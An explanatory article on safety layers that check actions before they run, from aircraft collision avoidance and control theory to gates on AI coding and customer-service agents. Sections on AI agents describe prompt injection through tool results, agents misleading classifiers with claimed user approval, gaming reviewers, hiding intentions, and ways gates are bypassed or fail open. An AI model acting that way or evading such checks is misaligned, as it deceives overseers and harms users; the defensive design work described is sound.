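# Safety layers that check and override an AI system's actions before they run

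## What is a safety layer that checks actions before they run?

A safety layer, or gate, is a component that sits between a system that chooses actions and the machinery that carries them out. It receives each proposed action before it runs and decides whether to allow it. Operating systems, fighter aircraft and robots have gates, and more recently so do AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files, send email or query a database. Different fields call the gate a shield, safety filter, run time assurance or guardrail, but its place in the system is the same. The primary model is whatever does the task and proposes the actions, which can be an agent's language model, a machine's controller or even a human pilot.

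Some ordinary products now check an AI agent's actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions of that coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans use an automated check from August 14, 2026, unless the user has chosen a different setting.

### Propose, decide, execute

The loop has three steps. First, the primary model proposes an action by writing a request in a fixed format, typically the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it. At this stage the request is only text. Next, the gate decides whether to let the request through, based on the request itself and any other information its designers supply, such as the user's instructions or the earlier actions in the session. Finally, the executor, an ordinary program, carries out what the gate has let through and returns the result to the primary model, which uses it to propose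 the next action.

A safety layer works only if the executor holds the login credentials and the primary model does not. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a design for business workflows, gives the credentials to a separate connector, so the agent cannot directly access the systems it is supposed to change. The connector must get a current permission from the gate before each consequential call. An engineer, not the agent, owns the register of actions that need permission, which also records whether each action is reversible.

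*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running tool-using agents, writes the middle step as a function:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

"Prompt" means asking the user. State is the current condition of the session, so the same command can get different decisions at different times. Policy is a stack of rules from several sources: hard safety checks, restrictions for the current run, the user's own rules, presets and defaults for each tool. The layering keeps a broad permission, such as "run any shell command", from cancelling a narrow prohibition.

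### Six decisions on one proposed action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that a whole team may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete every branch that matched. A gate that received this command could respond in any of six ways.

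- Allow. The executor runs the deletion as proposed. That would be right if the user had asked for exactly those remote branches to go.
- Block. The command never runs, and the agent gets a refusal, usually with a reason attached. Anthropic's gate would rule this way, because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.
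- Replace. The executor runs something else, say a command that merely lists the matching branches. In a machine the substitute is a fallback action such as braking.
- Escalate. The decision passes to a person, or to a slower and more careful checker. The user reads the names of the branches and answers yes or no.
- Slow. The command waits for some condition, for instance a finished backup of the repository.
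- Halt. The whole session stops. This makes sense when an agent keeps coming back with variants of a deletion that the gate has already blocked.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that a bare yes or no gives too few options for controlling agents, and proposes pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. Few systems offer all six. "Narrow", the least familiar, lets the action go ahead with fewer permissions, so the agent in the example might keep its access to the server but lose the right to delete there. Rollback differs from the others because it repairs an action that has already run. Tallam concedes that some effects can't be repaired, and a sent email is one example.

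The right decision depends on the context as well as the command. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for gates on agents, defines a class of actions that a gate should block whatever the context, such as dropping a production database. Most actions fall outside this class. For example, if an agent tries to delete database records after the user has said "clean up my test data", the specification would have the gate allow the deletion or at most ask for approval. "Clean up" therefore authorises a deletion here, though it doesn't in the other document. The two documents don't quite conflict, because the name "test data" implies that the data is disposable, while a remote branch may hold a colleague's work. But the difference shows that much of the gate's job is to interpret what the user meant.

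### How a gate differs from other safeguards

Safety training changes the primary model so that it proposes fewer harmful actions, while a gate leaves the model as it is and controls what happens to its proposals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this difference with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its unrestricted mode, the agent still runs on a model that OpenAI has trained to obey policy, but nothing in the environment enforces the policy. One reason they give for having a separate model make the approval decision is that training a model to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

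Text filters inspect a model's inputs or outputs. One would probably let the branch deletion through, since the command contains no offensive or secret material. Errico adds that software can hold back a bad sentence before anyone reads it, whereas a tool call takes effect at once. An agent can also commit a data breach through a sequence of actions that are each permitted, such as reading customer records and then sending an email.

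A sandbox limits which folders and network addresses actions can reach, but it doesn't judge individual actions. A sandbox with no network access would have saved the remote branches, but it would also have stopped the agent from uploading finished work to the same server. Many products therefore combine a sandbox with a gate. In Codex, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, and the gate checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the gate replaces the person who approves requests and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

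Security teams already run monitoring software that collects logs and raises alerts, but only after an action has happened. Reviewing an action afterward is sometimes enough. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists review after execution as a common pattern alongside approval beforehand. Anthropic lets edits to files inside the user's project skip its gate's classifier, partly because version control keeps the old text and a person can inspect the change later. If an action is irreversible, a later review can establish what went wrong but can't undo it.

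### Measuring a gate

A gate that sorts actions into safe and unsafe can mistakenly block a harmless action or allow a dangerous one. This table uses invented figures for a gate that receives 10,000 harmless actions and 20 dangerous ones.

| | Harmless action | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Gate lets it run | Correct: 9,900 | Miss: 2 |
| Gate stops it | False block: 100 | Correct: 18 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the gate lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10 per cent. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that, even at this low rate, they account for 100 of the gate's 118 blocks.

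Designers can usually reduce missed dangers by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, and the right balance depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) compare a lift with a fighter aircraft in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. If lift doors reopen for no reason, the passengers can take the stairs, so the designer accepts many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, has to keep false alarms very rare. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

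Both rates describe only the actions that the gate receives. Coverage is the share of consequential actions that reach it. Suppose that five more dangerous actions, besides the 20 in the table, bypass the gate. The miss rate is still 10 per cent, but 7 of the 25 dangerous actions, or 28 per cent, have run.

Coverage is hard to work out from published figures. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex inside OpenAI: of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox without review and 720 went to the gate, which denied 7. The gate reviewed 7.2 per cent of all actions, but its coverage could differ from that figure because most of the unreviewed actions may have been incapable of serious harm. Coverage depends on how tight the sandbox was and on what rules users had written. A sizeable minority had allowed any command that begins with the word "python", which lets a wide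 range of actions bypass the gate because a Python program can do almost anything that its user can.

Gates can also break down. A gate fails closed if its breakdown blocks every action, and fails open if its breakdown lets every action through. Claude Code lets users add checks, called hooks, that run before a tool call. By default, these mostly fail open. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* says that when a hook crashes or times out, the action normally proceeds as if the hook had returned no decision, and that a mistyped file path is enough to leave a policy unenforced. To make hooks fail closed, users must set the onFailure option to "block". Tallam's architecture fails closed throughout.

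Failing closed looks like the better default for a coding agent because it can usually wait. The choice is harder for aircraft. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It is therefore designed to fail open and leave the pilot in control.

### Where the idea comes from

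These gates derive from the reference monitor in operating-system security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, even if one of them was malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed checking every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The checking mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Aircraft engineers also put backup controllers between a command and the action. In May 2016 the collision-avoidance system Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground after its student pilot had passed out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, adopted the same arrangement and called it a shield.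 Gates on AI agents are the most recent version.

The 1972 requirements are still a fair test, and gates on agents do worst on the last one. Anderson judged one operating system of the day unfit to serve as its own reference monitor partly because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check in full. The gates in Claude Code and Codex are language models, which no one can test exhaustively either. Trębacz and colleagues say they do not expect reviewers of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

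### One more part that can go wrong

Engineers have long worried that any added safeguard is also another part that can fail. A gate can wrongly block or wrongly allow an action, it delays the actions it checks, and it can change the behaviour of the model it guards. In the Codex snapshot, the agent responded to the seven denials by finding a safer route four times and by stopping to ask the user three times. Those are good outcomes, but OpenAI also watches for attempts by the agent to game the reviewer. Engineers can't detect such changes in behaviour by scoring a gate on a fixed list of recorded actions. They need a closed-loop test, in which the gate's decisions affect what the primary model does next.

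The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though it may seem odd to rank preventing collisions last.

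## How does a safety layer take over from a controller in a machine?

A gate on a machine checks numerical commands, such as a steering angle, a thrust or a braking force, which the primary model proposes many times a second. The gate uses equations of motion to predict where each command would lead. If the equations are accurate enough, engineers can prove that the gate will keep the machine within its limits whatever the primary model proposes.

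### A car that has hit nothing and is already lost

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, so it needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, it can no longer stop in time. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

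Hobbs and colleagues use a similar car to separate two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule at the moment, which here means every position short of the wall. The safe set contains only the states from which some available control keeps the system within its limits for ever. If d is the distance to the wall, the car's margin is

h = d − v²/2a

and the car is in the safe set as long as h is zero or more. At 30 metres h is −10. A gate that checked only whether the car had hit the wall would approve every action until the crash. A useful gate has to act earlier, while the car can still stop.

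### Simplex: switching to a backup

The Simplex architecture pairs the primary model with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. In each cycle the gate predicts the state one step ahead and chooses between them:

- If the proposed action leads to a state in the safe set, it runs.
- Otherwise the backup controller's action runs.

Suppose the gate checks the car every tenth of a second, and the car is 42 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. If the primary model's proposed action is to hold that speed, the car will be 40 metres away at the next check, which is just enough distance to stop, so the gate allows the action. If the proposed action is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will be just under 40 metres away at 20.2 m/s and will need 40.8 metres to stop, so the gate brakes instead.

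This works because the backup controller, started anywhere in the safe set, keeps the machine in that set, and the gate runs any other action only if it also ends with the machine in the safe set. The proof doesn't depend on how the primary model works, so engineers can retrain or replace that model without repeating the proof.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity", also the title of his 2001 article. In his example, programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast one first, in isolation, and let it reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. One pass through the list then shows whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct,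 even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Sha argues that the gate only has to reject commands that might make the machine unrecoverable, and can let the rest through. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a second, simpler controller can handle. The simpler controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

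The primary model can enter only states from which the backup controller could return the machine to safety, so a weak backup limits what the primary model can do. The switch to the backup is also abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues mention a car whose only intervention is maximum braking, which passengers would dislike. Rapid switching back and forth can also wear out the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a safety layer at all where a simple controller could do the whole job.

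### Filters that make the smallest correction

An active set invariance filter doesn't switch controllers. It looks for the permitted input nearest to the proposed one, by solving a small optimisation problem in each cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the available inputs u, subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the proposed action and u is the action that will run. The term ḣ is the rate at which the margin h changes under u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constraint lets a large margin shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all, so h never becomes negative. If some available action can always satisfy the constraint, h is a control barrier function.

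Let u be the car's acceleration. The distance to the wall shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance v²/10 grows at rate vu/5, so ḣ = −v − vu/5. With α(h) = h/2, the constraint becomes u ≤ 5(h/(2v) − 1). The table shows this limit for a driver who wants to hold 20 m/s, at four distances from the wall.

| Distance to wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration the filter permits | What the filter does | What Simplex does |
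|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 80 m | +5 m/s² | Nothing | Nothing |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes at half force | Nothing |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brakes fully | Brakes fully |

The designer's choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 2h, it would not override this driver until 50 metres, and would then brake more sharply.

Choosing the barrier function h is harder. The distance to the wall doesn't work by itself, because the brakes change the speed at once and the distance only later, so the constraint would contain no term that the filter could adjust. Including the speed in h solves this for a car, but finding a suitable h for a complicated machine is the main difficulty of the method.

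An intervention that changes the controller's actions only slightly is worth having when engineers can find one. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people upload code over the internet to drive a swarm of real robots. The operators can't verify every program, but they want each experiment to run as written. The lab's filter treats the code as a black box and alters the robots' movements only as much as it must to prevent collisions.

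### Working out the safe set in advance or on the fly

Either kind of gate needs a way to check whether a state is safe. The explicit approach computes the set of safe states in advance. Checking a state then takes little computation, such as one line of arithmetic for the car. But computing the set may be intractable for a machine with many interacting variables, and methods that finish may return a set much smaller than the true one. The gate then intervenes when the machine is in no danger, which raises its false-block rate.

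The implicit approach simulates the backup controller forward from the predicted state. The gate accepts the proposed action if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a small region that engineers already know to be safe. That region can be a standstill for a car, or a circling pattern for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air. A new obstacle requires only a change to the simulation, whereas an explicit set would have to be recomputed.

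But the simulation has to run in every cycle, and its errors grow the further ahead it runs. It also treats a state as unrecoverable whenever that particular backup fails. If a car's backup can only brake, the gate treats 30 metres as too close even when there is room to swerve. Many systems combine the two approaches, computing a larger safe region beforehand so that the simulation can be shorter.

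Hobbs and colleagues ran Simplex and the filter, each in an explicit and an implicit version, on a simulated vehicle approaching an obstacle. All four gave the vehicle roughly the same freedom, though the filters were slightly more cautious because of α. The choice hardly matters for a system this simple, but for a complex one it depends mostly on what the engineers can compute.

### Giving control back

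A gate that has taken over needs a rule for when to return control. An unlatched gate returns control as soon as the warning clears, and may have to take over again a moment later. A latched gate waits for a separate condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a person's approval. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller kept control permanently, losing the performance that the primary model was meant to provide.

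*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that can return control to the primary model and does not require a verified backup controller. In each cycle, the primary model proposes one command. The backup controller then builds a sequence that starts with that command and is meant to end in a safe state, such as a car parked at the roadside. The gate simulates the sequence. If the sequence keeps the system safe indefinitely, the gate stores it and runs its first command. If it doesn't, or if the check takes too long, the gate runs the next command from the last sequence that passed. The primary model regains control as soon as one of its commands begins a sequence that passes.

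The safety proof works by induction. The system starts with a safe stored sequence, and the gate replaces it only with another safe one. Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial, because a gate could reject everything. They therefore also prove that the primary model keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and both the backup controller and the gate are optimal. This second theorem requires much stronger conditions than the first, and real components will seldom meet them exactly.

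In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided without the gate, but with it all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart as they crossed, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. A neural variant of Simplex also returns control to the primary model, and retrains that model after the gate rejects its proposals.

### Shields for systems that learn

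Reinforcement learning models learn by trial and error, so they will try dangerous actions. Designers can penalise these actions in the reward, but Hobbs and colleagues note that penalties don't guarantee safety. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield, a gate that a program derives from a rule and a model of the environment.

The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "never enter the crossing until the light has turned green". The environment model lists the possible states and what each action can lead to. The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an action only if none of its possible results is marked.

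The example of the car and the wall illustrates the procedure if the road is divided into cells. In each step, the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then it moves at the new speed. If it has no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, it can slow only to 1 and hits the wall, so the program marks that state as unsafe. If it has two free cells and a speed of 3, it can slow only to 2, which uses up both cells and puts it in the state just marked, so the program marks this state too. The states left unmarked at the end are the safe set.

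A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can let the learner choose and replace any forbidden action. Both methods enforce the safety rule from the first training step, as long as the environment model is right. The drawback is that the number of states multiplies with every variable the designer adds.

### The F-16 that recovered itself

Auto GCAS, the collision-avoidance system on the F-16, is an implicit Simplex gate in which the pilot takes the place of the primary model. It has a single fallback action, which is to roll the aircraft abruptly upright and pull up at about 5 G (five times the force of gravity). It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and compares it with a ground profile from stored elevation data. If the predicted path touches the ground profile, the system flies the manoeuvre and keeps control until the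 aircraft is clear of the terrain. Engineers could verify this one fixed manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their training.

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 G over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, and Auto GCAS took over at about the third call. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the pilot woke to the word "recover", saw the ground coming and started to pull up, but that the system had already begun to do so. His pull then added to the system's, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

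Auto GCAS is designed to act late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An alert pilot will normally have acted before then. The designers also kept the system from activating during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, and they let the pilot interrupt it or switch it off.

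Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated that count in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to the Russian-language news report *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week.

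The count comes from the manufacturer and includes only successes, so it can't give a miss rate. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. Its record in service may differ. Still, the case of the student who was unconscious in a dive is a very clear example of a useful override.

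An aircraft may face more than one danger at once. If a pilot flying low is about to hit another aircraft, diving to avoid it could be fatal. A combined system can consider only the avoidance manoeuvres that also clear the terrain. It chooses better manoeuvres than two separate gates, but costs more and takes longer to build. Separate gates are easier to verify, but they need a rule for which danger to handle first. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, so it may cross the edge of a no-fly zone to avoid a hill.

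### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on a correct model of the machine. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of 5, so it needs 67 metres to stop. A gate that applies its rule correctly but still uses the dry-road figure starts braking 40 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at almost 13 m/s.

Engineers can allow for this by specifying a range of disturbances and requiring the constraint to hold for all of them. The gate would then be set for the weakest braking in the range and would intervene at 67 metres even on dry days. The guarantee then covers more conditions, but the gate intervenes needlessly more often, and the guarantee still fails if the road is icier than the specified range allows.

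The sensors must also be accurate. If they overstate the distance by 5 metres, the gate begins braking at 35 metres and the car is still moving at 7 m/s when it arrives. Auto GCAS needs accurate navigation and terrain data, so its designers added checks on its inputs. In systems of this kind, software can check for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and reject readings outside a plausible range, though a wrong reading within that range can still pass.

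Finally, the backup has to work, and it has to act in time, because the car keeps moving during the gate's check. Sha says engineers must verify, among other things, that faults in the primary model cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software. In the black-box design, the backup controller may produce bad plans, but the machine must still be able to carry out the stored sequence, which a car with failed brakes could not do if the sequence required it to stop.

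### Safe at every step, but unable to finish

A proof also covers only the rules that someone wrote down, and for vehicles these usually concern collisions. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, study commands that are safe for the car but make its mission fail. A faulty route planner might skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste so much fuel that the car can't reach its goal. Their gate predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car would stay safe and could still complete its mission.

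They tested it in a driving simulator with deliberate planning faults, using 108 runs for each method.

| Gate | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% |
| Vehicle safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% |

The third row shows the same problem as the example of the car and the wall. That gate detected many of the faults, but the system completed no more missions than it did without a gate, because the gate often intervened after the mission could no longer be saved. Tsai and Hariri's own gate completed 52 per cent of missions when it predicted one step ahead, 72 per cent with four steps and 73 per cent with eight, so looking beyond four steps helped little. In runs without planning faults, it wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of feasible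 commands, with no steady trend as the number of steps grew.

These are simulations with faults that the researchers designed, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real roads. In all 30 unsuccessful runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the gate had triggered its fallback action, but the fallback wasn't enough. Detection was late or absent in only 9 of them. The fallback was to keep to the lane and slow down. In dense traffic, where 21 of the failures happened, this often left the car unable to get back to its route.

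## How do gates on AI agents decide what may run?

A gate on a car can calculate whether a proposed action leaves enough road to stop. No similar calculation works for a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), an email or a payment, because no physical quantity separates harmful ones from harmless ones. Deleting a folder is the same operation whether the folder holds scratch files or the only copy of someone's thesis. Anthropic makes this point about uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to a team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one.

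Whether an agent's action should run depends on who owns the data, who may see it and what the user asked for. A gate therefore has to assess authorisation (whether someone entitled to approve the action has done so) and how much harm the action is likely to do.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might propose a dangerous action. The agent may do more than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. A block stops the action whatever the reason, but designers plan for different threats. Anthropic tuned its gate to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Codex's gate to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

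Some gates apply written rules with ordinary code, and others ask a second language model.

### Rules over names, arguments and history

The simplest rule lists the tools an agent may use. This is too crude for most purposes, because an agent that may issue refunds should not issue every refund. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) lets rules depend on the arguments of the call, the company's own records and earlier events. In its example, a shop's customer-service agent handles an exchange that leaves a price difference to pay. Text planted in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the difference to an attacker's gift card, and the agent proposes to do so without asking the customer.

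LeanGuard has three kinds of rules. A permit names a class of actions that the agent may take, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. The gate combines them like this:

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no check ended in an error)

The gate blocks the exchange because the customer has not confirmed it and the gift card is not on the account. The condition about errors makes the gate fail closed. Without it, a rule such as "the order has not shipped" might count as true because the shipping status was missing.

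Rules about history use three operators. PREVIOUS means a condition held at the last relevant event, ONCE means it held at some earlier point, and SINCE means it has held continuously from some earlier event. A rule with ONCE can require the agent to look up an order before changing it, and can count only events that concern that order. The gate takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log, so a claim that the customer agreed, whether from the agent or in a planted note, can't satisfy a rule. A customer's confirmation covers one exact action and can be used only once.

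LeanGuard is named after Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. Sankar and colleagues used Lean to prove that, for every possible history, the gate's code gives the same answer as the mathematical definition of its rules. The proof excludes bugs in how the gate evaluates its rules, but the rules themselves may still be wrong.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, aim at prompt injection, and they first reduce each proposed action to a short record whose fields can take only a few values. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber, and the agent finds an account number in an email. The gate fills in the record in three ways:

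- Ordinary code fills in whatever follows directly from the session, such as whether this task permits the payment tool.
- A language model fills in fields that require reading, such as whether the account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. It must choose from a fixed list of values.
- Simple logic combines these fields into others, such as whether the destination is trustworthy.

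Fixed rules then determine which actions may run. Some limit each task to the tools and resources it needs. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on outbound actions that derive from planted content. A further layer sets conditions for doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether the agent has the right recipient.

Because the fields have finitely many values, Zhang and colleagues can check the rules against every possible record before deployment. They use Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to look for a record r and a decision v such that

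(r is a possible record) ∧ (the rules give decision v for r) ∧ (v breaks a safety requirement)

If Z3 finds such a pair, the rules have a gap and need revision. If it proves that none exists, an administrator can confirm the rules and put them into use. At run time, the gate only has to fill in the record and apply the rules.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the record. If the language model wrongly labels the attacker's account number as the user's own, the gate can approve a fraudulent payment even if every rule works correctly.

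### Checks inside the operating system

If an agent writes a script and runs it later, a rule on tool calls applies to the request to run the script but not to each operation inside it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, start another program or use the network. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel.

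ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and passes the labels on as data moves. A process that reads a file of secret keys acquires that file's label, and so does any file the process then writes. A rule can stop every process with that label from connecting to an outside address, even if the data has passed through many other files and processes first. Labels also support rules about the order of actions. One project's rule lets the agent commit code (save it to the project's history) only if the tests have passed since the last change to the source.

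A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens. "Notify" lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a reminder. "Kill" ends the process just after the operation, so it can prevent further damage but isn't strictly a gate. Operating systems have long had access controls, but these usually return only an error code. ActPlane adds a reason, such as a reminder to run the tests first, to show the agent how to comply.

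The kernel can observe a wide range of program actions, but it has little information about what they mean. ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, and a rule that names a particular command doesn't cover other ways of achieving the same effect.

### Who writes the rules, and what they leave out

Zheng and colleagues let the agent write many of the rules itself. They had studied programmers' instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 policies whose effects a computer could observe. Only 26 per cent of these named every command and path a rule would need. Another 64 per cent depended on details of the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9 per cent depended on the current task, as with a ban on updating dependencies without approval. An agent that has read the project and the request can fill in these details.

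An agent that writes its own restrictions could write weak ones. ActPlane therefore loads the rules that matter for safety before the agent starts, and the agent can add to them but not loosen them. If an attacker takes control of the agent while it is writing rules, the earlier rules still apply.

People keep more control in the other two systems, though language models still draft the rules. For LeanGuard, a model drafted rules from written customer-service policies and the researchers corrected them by hand, which produced 45 rules for 43 tools. For ActGov, a model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of harmless tasks and records of earlier failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov's rules on a set of tasks unlike those used to write them, the gate became so restrictive that the agent could finish few of its tasks.

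Translating ordinary language into formal rules is unreliable. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. The rate may differ for gate rules, which are not planning problems, but the danger is the same, because a proof can be valid even when the rule it relies on was mistranslated.

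Some policies can't become rules of this kind, such as the 17 per cent in the 64 projects that concerned only how the agent reasons, communicates or presents its output. LeanGuard can't model what an arbitrary shell command will do, so it blocks such commands. Its proofs also don't cover how to decide whether a user has consented, such as whether "yes, go on then" referred to a particular refund. These are serious gaps for a coding agent, which relies on shell commands and often has only loosely worded instructions to follow.

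### Claude Code's auto mode

Trębacz and colleagues write that their gate "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", which is true of any gate that uses a language model as its judge. Such a gate can assess a command that no rule mentions, but it may allow a command one time and block the same command the next. Anthropic's auto mode uses fixed rules for the easy cases and a language model for the rest, and a proposed action passes through up to three tiers.

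1. **Permission rules.** A built-in allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users can add rules of their own. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These go ahead without further checks.
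3. **The classifier.** This language model rules on everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it receives the same input again with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage takes little extra computation because the model can reuse most of its earlier processing. It is meant to clear harmless actions that the first stage flagged. The first stage has to be strict because the second can't catch a dangerous action that the first has already passed.

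### What the classifier is shown

The classifier's input consists mainly of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes all tool results and the agent's prose, including the descriptions attached to its calls.

The classifier isn't shown the agent's prose because it could mislead the classifier into a bad decision. An agent trying to finish its task might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the files were definitely its own. Tool results are also withheld because they can contain planted instructions. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address. If the agent tries to follow it, the classifier can block the tool call without reading the file, because the call shows keys going to an outside address that the user didn't ask for. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads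 them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack it.

If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that can't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic tested two alternatives. When it included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript gave the agent's framing more influence. When it included only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

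Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, partly in response to simulated attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. Before an upload, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier receives the repository's current status. These additions look like a sensible compromise because they give the classifier facts about the environment without exposing it to the agent's arguments.

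### Block rules, consent and hard denials

A fixed prompt tells the classifier to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents, which are in the earlier tool call. The classifier then checks whether a block rule matches, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action.

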